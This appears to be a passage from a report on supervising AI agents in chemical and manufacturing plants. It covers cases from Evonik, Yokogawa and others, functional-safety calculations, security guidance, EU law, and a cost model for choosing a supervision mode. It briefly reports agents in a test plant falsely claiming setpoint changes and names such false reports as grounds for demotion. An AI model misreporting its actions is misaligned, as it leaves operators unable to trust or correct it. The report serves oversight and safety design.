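The longest-running cases of AI control predate language-model agents. In early 2022 the Japanese control supplier Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning program run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand. The program controlled a fixed set of variables for a fixed purpose, so it resembled an advanced controller more than an agent that plans its own work. TwinThread claims five years of unattended quality optimisation, probably by a similar program. In both cases the software acted without human approval, but the published claims come from the suppliers and their customers.

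The German company Evonik has published more detail about a system with less authority. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company uses AI process models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Full simulations of a chemical process are slow, so Evonik ran more than a million of them in advance and built faster models that combine AI with the underlying physics and chemistry. When the feedstock changes, these models recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything.

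Evonik's researchers reported in a journal in October 2026 that daily steam consumption in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators began using the system's dashboard in late 2024. Product quality stayed within its limits. This is a before-and-after comparison by the company's own staff, so changes in feedstock, throughput or the attention operators paid to steam could explain part of the saving. The result is still useful evidence about supervision because people made every adjustment. Evonik is now developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically. A careful report on that step could show how much more the plant saves when nobody has to approve changes, which a company needs to know before it removes the approval step.

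Language-model agents in commercial plants have so far mostly been advisory. Bayer's agent retrieves production reports. etn.fi's *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri* describes a maintenance agent from the Finnish company Rotomate, whose customers include the steelmaker SSAB. Conventional signal processing analyses a machine's vibration, and language-model agents combine the result with manufacturers' maintenance documents to produce a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a proposed job. A person confirms every decision. Rotomate's chief executive, Mikko Kuusisto, expects later versions to order parts and create work orders, but says that letting the AI start physical maintenance is not a near-term goal because of safety and liability.

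Sight Machine (2026), an American maker of manufacturing software, divides the work similarly. Its agents look for causes of lost quality and downtime, and process experts approve their proposals. The recommendations arrive in programs such as Microsoft Teams. This is convenient, but experts may be approving changes between unrelated messages, which is not ideal for careful checking.

Two larger suppliers have announced plans. Honeywell intends to deploy an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria to identify production constraints and support operating decisions. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that those companies are developing agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions. Recommending and initiating are different autonomy levels, so a buyer would have to find out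 which actions the agents can start by themselves. The agents could build on Schneider Electric's three years of experience at the Chilean paper producer CMPC, but that experience is with a system that monitors the health of the control equipment.

Miljö & Utveckling's *AI-system kan göra industrin mer effektiv och hållbar* reports on tests of software agents at Örebro University in Sweden. The agents handle scheduling, maintenance and energy use in robotic assembly cells. The system tries changes in digital twins first, and operators can follow and steer production through augmented reality. In the tests, energy use fell by 28 per cent, production time by about 24 per cent, errors by more than 65 per cent and stoppages by more than half.

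The energy and time savings are probably closely related. If both figures refer to the same amount of work, the cells used 72 per cent of the energy in 76 per cent of the time, so their average power fell by only about 5 per cent. Most of the energy saving would then come from finishing sooner. The researchers plan to test the system on a larger scale, where breakdowns elsewhere in the factory might reduce the time savings.

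The table rates each case on HiveMQ's four-level scale, where Level 1 is monitoring, Level 2 is recommending, Level 3 is acting within strict limits and Level 4 is coordinating several systems. The ratings are based on a literal reading of the definitions, and several of the systems are not agents in the usual sense.

| Case | Type of AI | What people do | Level | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
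| Korean dry-room plant (Joo and Kim) | Language-model agents | Set limits in advance | 3 | Researchers |
| Örebro assembly cells | Software agents with twins | Follow and steer production | 3 or 4 | University, through the trade press |
| Evonik distillation | Process models with AI | Review and make each change | 2 | Company researchers, in a journal |
| Yokogawa and JSR | Reinforcement learning | Let the program act without approval | 3 | The companies |
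| TwinThread's customers | Closed-loop optimiser | Leave the setpoints to the software | 3 | The supplier |
| Bayer | Agent that retrieves reports | Ask for reports and use them | 1 at most | Trade press |
| Rotomate | Language-model agents on vibration analysis | Confirm every decision | 2 | The supplier |
| Sight Machine | Agents that investigate production data | Approve proposals | 2 | The supplier |
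| Honeywell at Dangote | AI platform | Make the operating decisions | 2, if it works as announced | No results yet |
| Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE | AI agents | Keep critical decisions | 2 or 3 | No results yet |

The commercial systems at Level 3 are narrow optimisers, and the commercial language-model agents are at Level 2 or below. The Korean test plant is the exception, where language-model agents operate at Level 3 on real equipment.

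### Few live trials and fewer near misses

Fourteen runs on one test plant are not enough to establish how reliable such agents are. At least four of the runs contained false reports of setpoint changes. If exactly four did, and the runs were a fair sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run share of such runs is about 8 to 58 per cent. The agents would need very different supervision at the two ends of that range. The runs are also weak evidence of how agents would perform on a dryer, a refinery or a packaging line, where they would have different tools and could fail in different ways.

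Data on near misses would help fill the gap, since near misses happen more often than accidents. Joo and Kim published an unusually useful set, because their 25 refused commands show which limits the agents ran into. A supplier that claims five years of autonomous operation could likewise publish how many changes the limits blocked, how often an operator took over, and how many batches went wrong. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a plant with no accidents has a good optimiser or a poor one behind good limits.

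Companies also have little reason to publish failed pilots, so the published cases probably look better than average. Some of the material is advertising, even when it carries a respected magazine's name. For example, MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) praises "living digital twins" and carries a notice that the magazine's custom-content arm produced it in partnership with the software supplier AVEVA. The failure at RISE became public because a research institute with no product to sell ran the trial in a simulator.

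The largest gap is that none of these trials tested the same agent on the same faults with a human in the loop, on the loop and above it. The grid experiment comes closest because it ran one model with and without an approval gate, but it compared two versions of the software and did not measure how well people supervise. The simulated formaldehyde plant experiments did measure people, but the AI could only advise.

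Such a comparison would be expensive if it relied on ordinary production. Suppose that harmful outcomes occur in 2 per cent of runs under one arrangement and 1 per cent under another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs for each arrangement, which comes to about 2,300. An agent can work through that many simulated runs overnight, but a human supervisor has to watch in real time. At 20 minutes a run, each arrangement would take more than 770 hours of somebody's attention.

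Planting a fault in every run, as RISE did with its moisture sensor, keeps the number of runs needed for the comparison practical. If supervisors on the loop let 40 per cent of the faults cause damage and those in another arrangement let 20 per cent do so, about 80 runs of each arrangement, or some 27 hours of watching, would be enough to detect the difference. But people who meet a fault every 20 minutes will be far more alert than an operator who hasn't seen one for weeks. Researchers would need to add long uneventful sessions to find out how much of that alertness lasts on a real shift.

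## What do safety standards, security guidance and law require?

Safety standards and EU law mostly let a plant decide how people supervise an agent that only optimises production. They become strict when the agent performs a safety function or when its failure could hurt someone. CISA and eight partner agencies make the clearest official call for a human in the loop during live control, but their guidance is voluntary.

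### What an agent does to the safety calculation

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong, such as a cutoff that shuts the steam when the dryer overheats. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels are:

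| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The accident rate is roughly

accidents per year = *D* × *PFD*,

where *D* is how often per year the process needs the safety function and *PFD* is the function's probability of failure on demand. Suppose the dryer overheats dangerously once in ten years under conventional control, and the steam cutoff fails one time in 200. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If an agent's setpoints raise the overheating to once a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years. The agent has no access to the cutoff, yet the dryer is ten times as dangerous. A plant that adds an agent therefore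 has to redo this calculation as well as keep the safety system separate.

Under IEC 61511, engineers doing this calculation may not assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Joo and Kim's 14 runs are far too few to justify assuming a lower failure rate for an agent.

Even an agent that only manages work orders can weaken a safety function. If a cutoff develops hidden faults at a rate of *λ* a year and technicians test it every *T* years,

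*PFD* ≈ *λT* / 2.

With *λ* at 0.01 and a yearly test, the result is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If a maintenance agent postpones the test by a year, the result rises to 0.01 and the cutoff drops to SIL 1, even though no setpoint has changed. Tests of safety equipment therefore belong on the list of jobs that an agent may never reschedule.

### Why an agent is hard to credit as protection

A company might want to use the agent itself as a safety function, for instance to watch the dryer and close the steam valve in an emergency. IEC 61508 makes this difficult because it requires engineers to specify what a safety function does and verify the software against that specification, and a language model has no such specification.

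Testing alone would take too long. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for Siemens' target, showing that an agent fails less than one time in 100 takes 300 emergencies without a failure, and showing less than one in 1,000 takes 3,000. Engineers can estimate how often a conventional cutoff will fail from the failure rates of its sensor, relay and valve, but they can't do this for a language model, which has no such parts. A new version of the model would also make much of the old test record irrelevant.

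Lack of independence is another obstacle. If one agent both sets the temperature and guards against overheating, the same misreading can cause the overheating and hide it. IEC 61511 lets engineers credit an ordinary control system with cutting a risk by a factor of ten at most. They shouldn't credit an agent with even that much risk reduction for dangers it creates itself.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry is older than today's language models, but it describes a task similar to the one in the Imperial College experiments, where agents planned how to recover from a fault.

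The newer work on AI starts from a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A dryer with an agent and an independent steam cutoff is an example of the second. An agent that helps design the cutoff in an offline twin would be an example of the third, so confining an agent to a twin doesn't remove every safety question.

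The testing company Nemko points out that a technical report offers information and good practice but sets no mandatory requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

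None of these documents specifies who must approve an ordinary setpoint change, so the plant decides which of the three modes of supervision to use. IEC standards are voluntary in themselves, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as good practice, and a hazardous plant that departs from them should expect to justify its alternative.

### What the security agencies advise

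In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in which they ask owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. The agencies cite safety and delay, and warn that a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. The guidance doesn't forbid unattended control, so an owner with a good reason could let an agent trim a setpoint unattended and still follow it.

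The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They say language models typically work at the business level, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An agent that writes setpoints to a PLC is well outside that typical use.

Under the advice on separation, owners should also find out whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and their contracts should give the operator control over switching AI features off. Logs should record the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. At the dryer, an investigator could then tell whether the agent or the night operator had entered 76 °C.

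CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system in stages, first on equipment built for testing and then on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware. They recommend moving it into production only after enough of this testing, and treating its first period there as further testing.

Owners should set thresholds, such as a drop in the AI's performance, at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail. Operators need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. Such checks might have exposed the false moisture readings in the Swedish timber-dryer trial.

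Under the guidance, owners should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and the AI catches 90 per cent of faults but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy hours. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms are real, even though it is right in about 99 per cent of hours. An operator who approves the AI's proposed responses will soon learn to distrust them.

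The document creates no legal duties, and its disclaimer states that every action under it is voluntary. An owner who ignores it may still have to explain that choice to an insurer or a court after an accident.

### When the EU's human-oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state. A button that halts an agent halfway through switching nitrogen supplies at the methanol tank would not meet the safe-state requirement.

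Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each industrial action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it if they can actually intervene. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves some room for a human above the loop. But an engineer who only reads a log once a week can't interrupt anything, so a plant relying on this would probably also need someone on shift who can detect trouble and stop the agent. The Act separately requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

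Whether an industrial agent is high-risk often depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the definition, which now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers them. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, systems meant solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function.

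An agent that saves steam at the dryer therefore falls outside the first half of the definition. It may fall within the second half, because a bad setpoint might start a fire if the product is flammable. The plant could argue that the independent steam cutoff prevents the agent's failure from endangering anyone. That argument seems reasonable if the calculation above supports it, but no court has yet tested the new wording.

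Article 14 can reach a plant by two direct routes:

- **Listed uses.** The Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other uses, so an agent that protects a gas network could qualify, while one at a food dryer would not. The list also includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, which could catch a factory scheduling agent. These duties start on 2 December 2027.
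- **Regulated products.** An AI safety component in certain products is high-risk if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain on the list of products to which the Act applies directly. These duties start on 2 August 2028.

The second route may narrow, because the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply.

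Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could matter a great deal for agents because suppliers often replace the underlying language models. The European Union's amendment does not settle whether a new model in an otherwise unchanged agent is a significant change, so a plant should ask its supplier before accepting the update.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent under development can try 90 °C in an offline digital twin without falling under the Act, but a trial on a working dryer may fall under it.

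Organisations that provide or use AI of any risk class must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though the Omnibus made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What changes for machinery

Machinery used to be on the same AI Act list as pressure equipment. According to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, the Omnibus negotiations nearly failed over industrial AI because the European Parliament wanted to remove all regulated products from the Act's direct reach. The final text removed only machinery. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

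The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, and several of its safety requirements concern autonomy. If a machine's control system has "self-evolving" behaviour and can work at varying levels of autonomy, it must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, a limit that resembles an operating envelope. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times.

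It is unsettled whether a language model counts as self-evolving if nobody retrains it after installation, since its answers vary even though its parameters stay the same.

The regulation comes closest to requiring a human on the loop in its stricter rule for driverless mobile machines, such as autonomous forklifts. These machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person see what they are doing, receive warnings of danger and stop them remotely. They must not run when that function is off.

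A plant that connects an agent to an old dryer usually remains a user of the machine, but it can take on a manufacturer's duties if the connection is a "substantial modification", which can be a digital change. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. Letting an agent adjust a setpoint within a narrow range that the existing cutoff already covers might not qualify, but letting it rewrite the control logic is more likely to.

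Critics see a gap before the new AI requirements arrive. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian and leaves no record of why. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties, such as those on data governance and quality management, and that voluntary standards can't replace them. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, partly answers this concern in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It says that the regulation's existing health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

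Both points are fair, but the transfer is not the main cause of the gap. Under the Omnibus timetable, the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited just as long if it had stayed on the original list. The transfer will weaken protection only if the Commission is late or writes softer requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait, because even before harmonised standards exist they must carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

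The table shows how each text treats supervision. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the texts uses "on the loop" and "above the loop" in the way this subject requires.

| Text | Status | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, often treated as good practice | Plant's choice for ordinary control |
| ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety | Advice | Plant's choice |
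| CISA and partners | Advice | In the loop preferred for live control |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | On the loop accepted; above the loop doubtful unless someone can also step in |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Limits set in advance plus the ability to correct; on the loop for driverless mobile machines |
| AI requirements for machinery | Binding once adopted, due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Must reflect Article 14 |

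### Standards and tests still being drafted

CISA and its partners note that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing rather than OT. The planned IEC 63718 series on industrial agents is meant to help fill that gap. Legat lists its planned topics as including autonomy levels, design patterns, quality indicators and "black box" measures of a system's performance. Black-box measures, which are based on what an agent does, would be useful to a buyer who can't inspect the language model. Until the part on autonomy levels is finished, a plant operator can't ask a supplier for an agent at "IEC Level 3".

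The work is also split between committees. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is writing the specification on functional safety, but Legat reports that it had not yet considered agents. The IEC group on industrial agents belongs to a different committee. Unless the two coordinate, a supplier could meet a future standard for agents and still leave the safety engineer's questions unanswered.

EU rules for assessors already mention AI agents. The Omnibus lists codes that testing organisations use to state which kinds of AI they want authorisation to assess, and "Agentic AI" comes under the code for emerging technologies. The code shows which organisations claim the relevant expertise, but it does not create a test or a pass mark.

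China has moved faster on how agents identify themselves and communicate. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports seven national standards covering areas such as identity codes, capability descriptions and tool use. The organisers of the launch event issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. A traceable identity would help a plant keep the kind of log that the security agencies recommend. But the standards are "guiding" rules for agents in general, and none of the seven is devoted to human oversight.

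An industrial AI conference in Beijing on 1–3 December 2026 included a forum on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a senior official said at the same event that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI. Nothing said at a forum is binding, and a plant can rely on a reliability test only if it knows which faults the testers introduced, how many runs they made and whether a person could step in. If an operator approved every action during the test, a pass doesn't show that the agent is safe without one.

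## How can a plant decide which level to grant?

A plant can grant an agent the level that leaves the most value after subtracting losses from uncaught errors and the cost of supervision. This calculation is appropriate only where the process is in a safe state, the agent has a tested record in similar conditions, and a mistake can cost money but can't injure anyone. Conditions change from hour to hour, so the agent's level may have to change too.

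### Safe or unsafe, trained or untrained

LNS Research sorts operating conditions by whether the process is inside its safe operating envelope and whether the agent's training covers the situation. It recommends a different kind of control for each combination:

| Conditions | Control that LNS recommends | Example at the dryer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trained | The agent may act by itself | Steady production of a familiar product |
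| Safe and untrained | Fixed-rule control, supervised learning or a human in the loop | A new product that tolerates heat well |
| Unsafe and trained | Fixed-rule systems take over, and the software only records what the agent recommends | Overheating from a fan fault that appears in the agent's data |
| Unsafe and untrained | No operation at all | Overheating from a fault that nobody has seen before |

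In LNS, "the most deceptive zone" means unsafe conditions that the agent has trained for. An agent with data on dozens of overheated dryers may give good advice about the next one, but nobody can guarantee that any single answer is right.

It is less clear what "no operation" means when conditions are both unsafe and unfamiliar. Van Schalkwyk takes it to mean an immediate switch to human control. At the dryer, that switch may be too slow, and turning off the agent doesn't cool the air, so the steam cutoff has to act first, whoever is in charge afterwards.

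"Trained" also needs adapting for language models. LNS assumes a model that learns from a known set of data, and warns that such a model can't extrapolate. A language model has learned from a vast body of text, and the plant has no list of what was in it. The model may cope with some situations it has never met, but nobody can predict which. For these agents, "tested" is a more useful word, meaning that the agent has handled this product, in this plant state, in recorded trials. The software that enforces the envelope should check this, because the agent may not recognise when conditions are unfamiliar.

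### How authority can change during one shift

Manditereza's suggestion that an agent should only monitor during start-ups fits this grid, since a cold dryer behaves differently from one in steady production. One shift might look like this:

| Time | Condition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Start-up | Monitor and raise alerts |
| 07:30 | Steady production, familiar product | Change the setpoint within its envelope, with a human above the loop |
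| 10:30 | First load of a new product | Propose changes for an operator to approve |
| 12:00 | Familiar product again, readings steady | Change the setpoint within its envelope |
| 13:20 | Moisture sensor fails a calibration check | Monitor and raise alerts |

The software should reduce authority immediately but restore it slowly. If write access returned as soon as readings looked steady, the agent could lose and regain it several times an hour when a dryer runs close to a boundary. A waiting period of perhaps 30 minutes prevents that. After the sensor fault, a technician should also confirm the repair before the agent regains access. The operator's screen must always show the current level, or the operator may assume that the agent is handling a problem it can only report.

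Van Schalkwyk describes setting an agent's authority at three levels of a company. The organisation sets a baseline, managers adjust it for their areas, and supervisors adjust it for individual tasks as conditions change. This is sensible if managers and supervisors can only tighten the limits set above them, because a supervisor who is behind on the night's production target is in a poor position to judge whether the agent needs more freedom.

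### What one action is worth

When conditions are safe and the agent has a tested record, the plant still has to choose among the three modes of supervision. A simple model gives the expected value of one action as

*V* = *b* − *e*(1 − *c*)*L* − *s*,

where *b* is the benefit of the action, *e* the error rate, *c* the share of errors that someone or something catches in time, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *s* the cost of supervision.

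These figures are illustrative. Suppose an action brings a benefit of €20 and the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Oversight in the loop catches 90 per cent of errors and costs €10 per action, oversight on the loop catches 80 per cent and costs €2, and oversight above the loop catches 40 per cent and costs €0.50. Automatic checks would have to catch most of that 40 per cent, since a weekly review is too late for most batches.

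| Loss from an uncaught error | In the loop | On the loop | Above the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €9.80 | €17.60 | €18.30 |
| €2,000 | €8.00 | €14.00 | €7.50 |
| €9,000 | €1.00 | €0.00 | −€34.50 |
| €20,000 | −€10.00 | −€22.00 | −€100.50 |

With these figures, human-above-the-loop control is best when an error costs less than €375, human-on-the-loop control from €375 to €8,000, and human-in-the-loop control from €8,000 to €10,000. Above €10,000, no live action is worthwhile, and the plant should limit the agent to monitoring or an offline twin.

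The range for approving every action is narrow because the €10 cost of approval uses up half the benefit before any error occurs. If waiting for approval also halves the benefit to €10, the cost uses up all of it, and approval doesn't pay at any size of loss.

The share of errors that supervisors catch is the hardest figure to estimate, and it strongly affects which mode is best. An accountant can work out what a batch costs, but a plant can measure the catch rate only by testing real supervisors. If the operator on the loop is watching too many agents and catches 50 per cent of errors instead of 80, human-on-the-loop control is best only for losses between €1,500 and €2,000. A plant that took the 80 per cent figure from a quiet demonstration could easily choose the wrong mode.

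The model also leaves out the cost of a caught error, after which the operator may have to cool the dryer and start again, and the cost of a cautious reviewer rejecting good proposals. It is better for finding which figure the decision depends on than for deciding close cases.

### How a tight envelope changes the answer

An operating envelope can change which mode is best by capping the loss. If a bad setpoint could ruin a €9,000 batch, the best choice is human-in-the-loop control, worth €1 per action. If tight limits on range and rate reduce the worst outcome to another hour of drying, which costs €300, the best choice becomes human-above-the-loop control, worth €17.70 per action.

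The limits will also block some useful changes. Even if they cut the benefit per action from €20 to €12, human-above-the-loop control is still worth €9.70. A plant may therefore gain more by spending on a better envelope than on another supervisor.

But the cap works only for failures that the envelope covers. Suppose one error in 50 falls outside the envelope and costs the full €9,000, as might happen if nobody added a heat-sensitive product to the rules before it arrived. The average loss per uncaught error rises from €300 to €474, and human-on-the-loop control becomes slightly better again. The plant needs to estimate how often the envelope will miss a failure, and the plant's record of past surprises is probably the best place to start.

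### Why average cost is the wrong test for injury

The same formula gives unacceptable answers when a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury, and the company puts the cost of an injury at €5 million. The expected cost is €5 per action, so an action with a benefit of €20 still appears worthwhile.

A dryer agent that uses all its 1,008 chances to act each week makes about 52,000 changes a year. At that rate, one dryer injures someone about every 19 years, and a site with forty such dryers injures about two people a year. The small cost per action makes these injuries easy to overlook. Comparing that cost with savings also weighs harm to a worker against gains to the company. If an explosion closes the plant, there may be no later savings to offset the loss.

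The plant should therefore first set a maximum frequency for each kind of severe accident, then use the value model only to choose among the levels that meet those limits. Similarly, in the framework that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable before they settle on a permission. Zheng and colleagues add that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

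Testing the agent can't show that such a rare event is rare enough, so the plant has to meet the limit through independent protection such as the steam cutoff.

### How much evidence a promotion needs

The 3/*n* rule shows how little a short run of successes proves. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the agent could still be failing 1 per cent of the time, or about ten times a week at the dryer. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

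More evidence widens the range of actions an agent can take with light supervision. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1 per cent and every threshold in the value model is ten times higher, so human-above-the-loop control is best for losses up to €3,750 instead of €375.

The dryer agent could make 300 changes in just over two days, but those changes would be far from independent. Statisticians adjust for this with

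*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the runs within a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 300 changes come from 30 batches of ten and *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent runs. The bound is then about 5.5 per cent.

Simulated runs are also weaker evidence, because they reproduce the digital twin's errors. Runs in steady production show little about how the agent will perform during start-ups, so the plant needs separate evidence for each condition in which it wants the agent to act.

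A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the plant's checks reveal half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2 per cent. The plant must also fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-run test. If a plant tests 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent.

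Suppliers tend to describe moving an agent to a higher level as a series of steps, without giving numbers. Ford (2026) describes Honeywell's version in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, an assistant predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead and left the response to operators. In a pilot at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais site, an agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight. Ford treats each step as evidence for the next, which is reasonable, but he doesn't report how many situations the Borouge agent handled or how many it got wrong, so a plant couldn't use his account to set its own level.

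Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why supervised action was acceptable for ExxonMobil's data-repair system, though they don't give a numerical test either. People can check its results against independent data, each component agent reasons through only three or four steps, and its repairs are reversible. A company could start the same system at A2, where it only recommends repairs, and promote it to A3 as the tools for undoing mistakes improve. Promotion can therefore depend on changes outside the agent as well as on the agent's record.

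LNS Research's *5 Reasons Your Intelligent Supply Network Will Fail* advises companies to fix faulty processes and unreliable data before bringing in agents, then hand over one decision at a time under human supervision. It mentions an automated inspection system that made many wrong reject decisions because nobody had fixed the underlying process. Handing over one decision at a time also makes the evidence easier to interpret. If an agent gains control of the setpoint and the maintenance schedule in the same week and scrap rises, staff won't know which change to undo.

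### When to take authority back

Demotion should need much less evidence than promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually results only in some lost savings and extra supervision. Any one of the following should be enough: a serious error, a command that reached the equipment without passing the checks, or an agent's report of a change it never made.

For minor errors, the plant can decide in advance how many will trigger a demotion. Suppose it promoted the dryer agent expecting at most one failure in 1,000 changes, or about one a week. At that rate, a rule that demotes the agent after four failures in a week would do so unnecessarily in about 2 per cent of weeks, or about once a year. If the true rate had risen to 1 per cent, the rule would almost certainly demote the agent within the first week if reviewers found every error, but only a little more than half the time if they found 40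 per cent of them.

Some changes should cancel an agent's promotion even if nothing has gone wrong. A new version of the language model, a different sensor or a rebuilt heating coil makes part of the old record irrelevant. The agent can go back to making proposals while the plant repeats the most important tests. A change in supervision should also cancel the promotion, for example if the night shift loses the operator whose presence justified human-on-the-loop control.

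Under ExxonMobil's framework, reviewers can demote a system from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. But people also have to be ready to take the work back. A plant that has removed the staff who used to set the dryer by hand may be unable to demote the agent.

### Who should set the escalation thresholds

In an article for ISM, Dijam Panigrahi, a co-founder of the software company Grid Raster, proposes replacing the single approval gate with three zones. The agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions. It pauses for a quick confirmation when risk or novelty is moderate, and escalates high-risk or very unfamiliar cases for a full review before acting. At the dryer, the agent would make a small change for a familiar product, pause before an unusually large step, and escalate a request for 78 °C.

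Panigrahi wants operations managers to be responsible for these thresholds. Software suppliers look for settings that suit many customers, and IT departments look after uptime and security. Neither knows what a needless interruption or a missed problem costs on a particular line. Operations staff are best able to estimate *L* in the value model.

They are also under pressure to keep production moving, which gives them a reason to loosen the thresholds. A safety engineer should therefore have the power to tighten any threshold, and should set those that concern injury. Ford wants companies to spell out which actions an AI may only suggest, which it may carry out, and when an operator or the existing control system overrules it. Written rules make an unannounced change to a threshold easier to spot.

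### Measures that show whether review is real

Panigrahi suggests tracking the escalation rate over time. He considers a flat rate a warning sign when the volume of work is growing, because the software may not be learning to separate routine cases from unusual ones. But the rate will also stay flat if the mix of cases stays the same, and it will fall if somebody loosens the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without a record of threshold changes.

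He also recommends measuring how long people take to resolve escalated cases. If an operator clears 40 requests in ten minutes, they spent an average of 15 seconds on each. A long average is harder to interpret, since the operator may have worked carefully or left a request unopened for an hour. Recording when the operator opened each request distinguishes the two.

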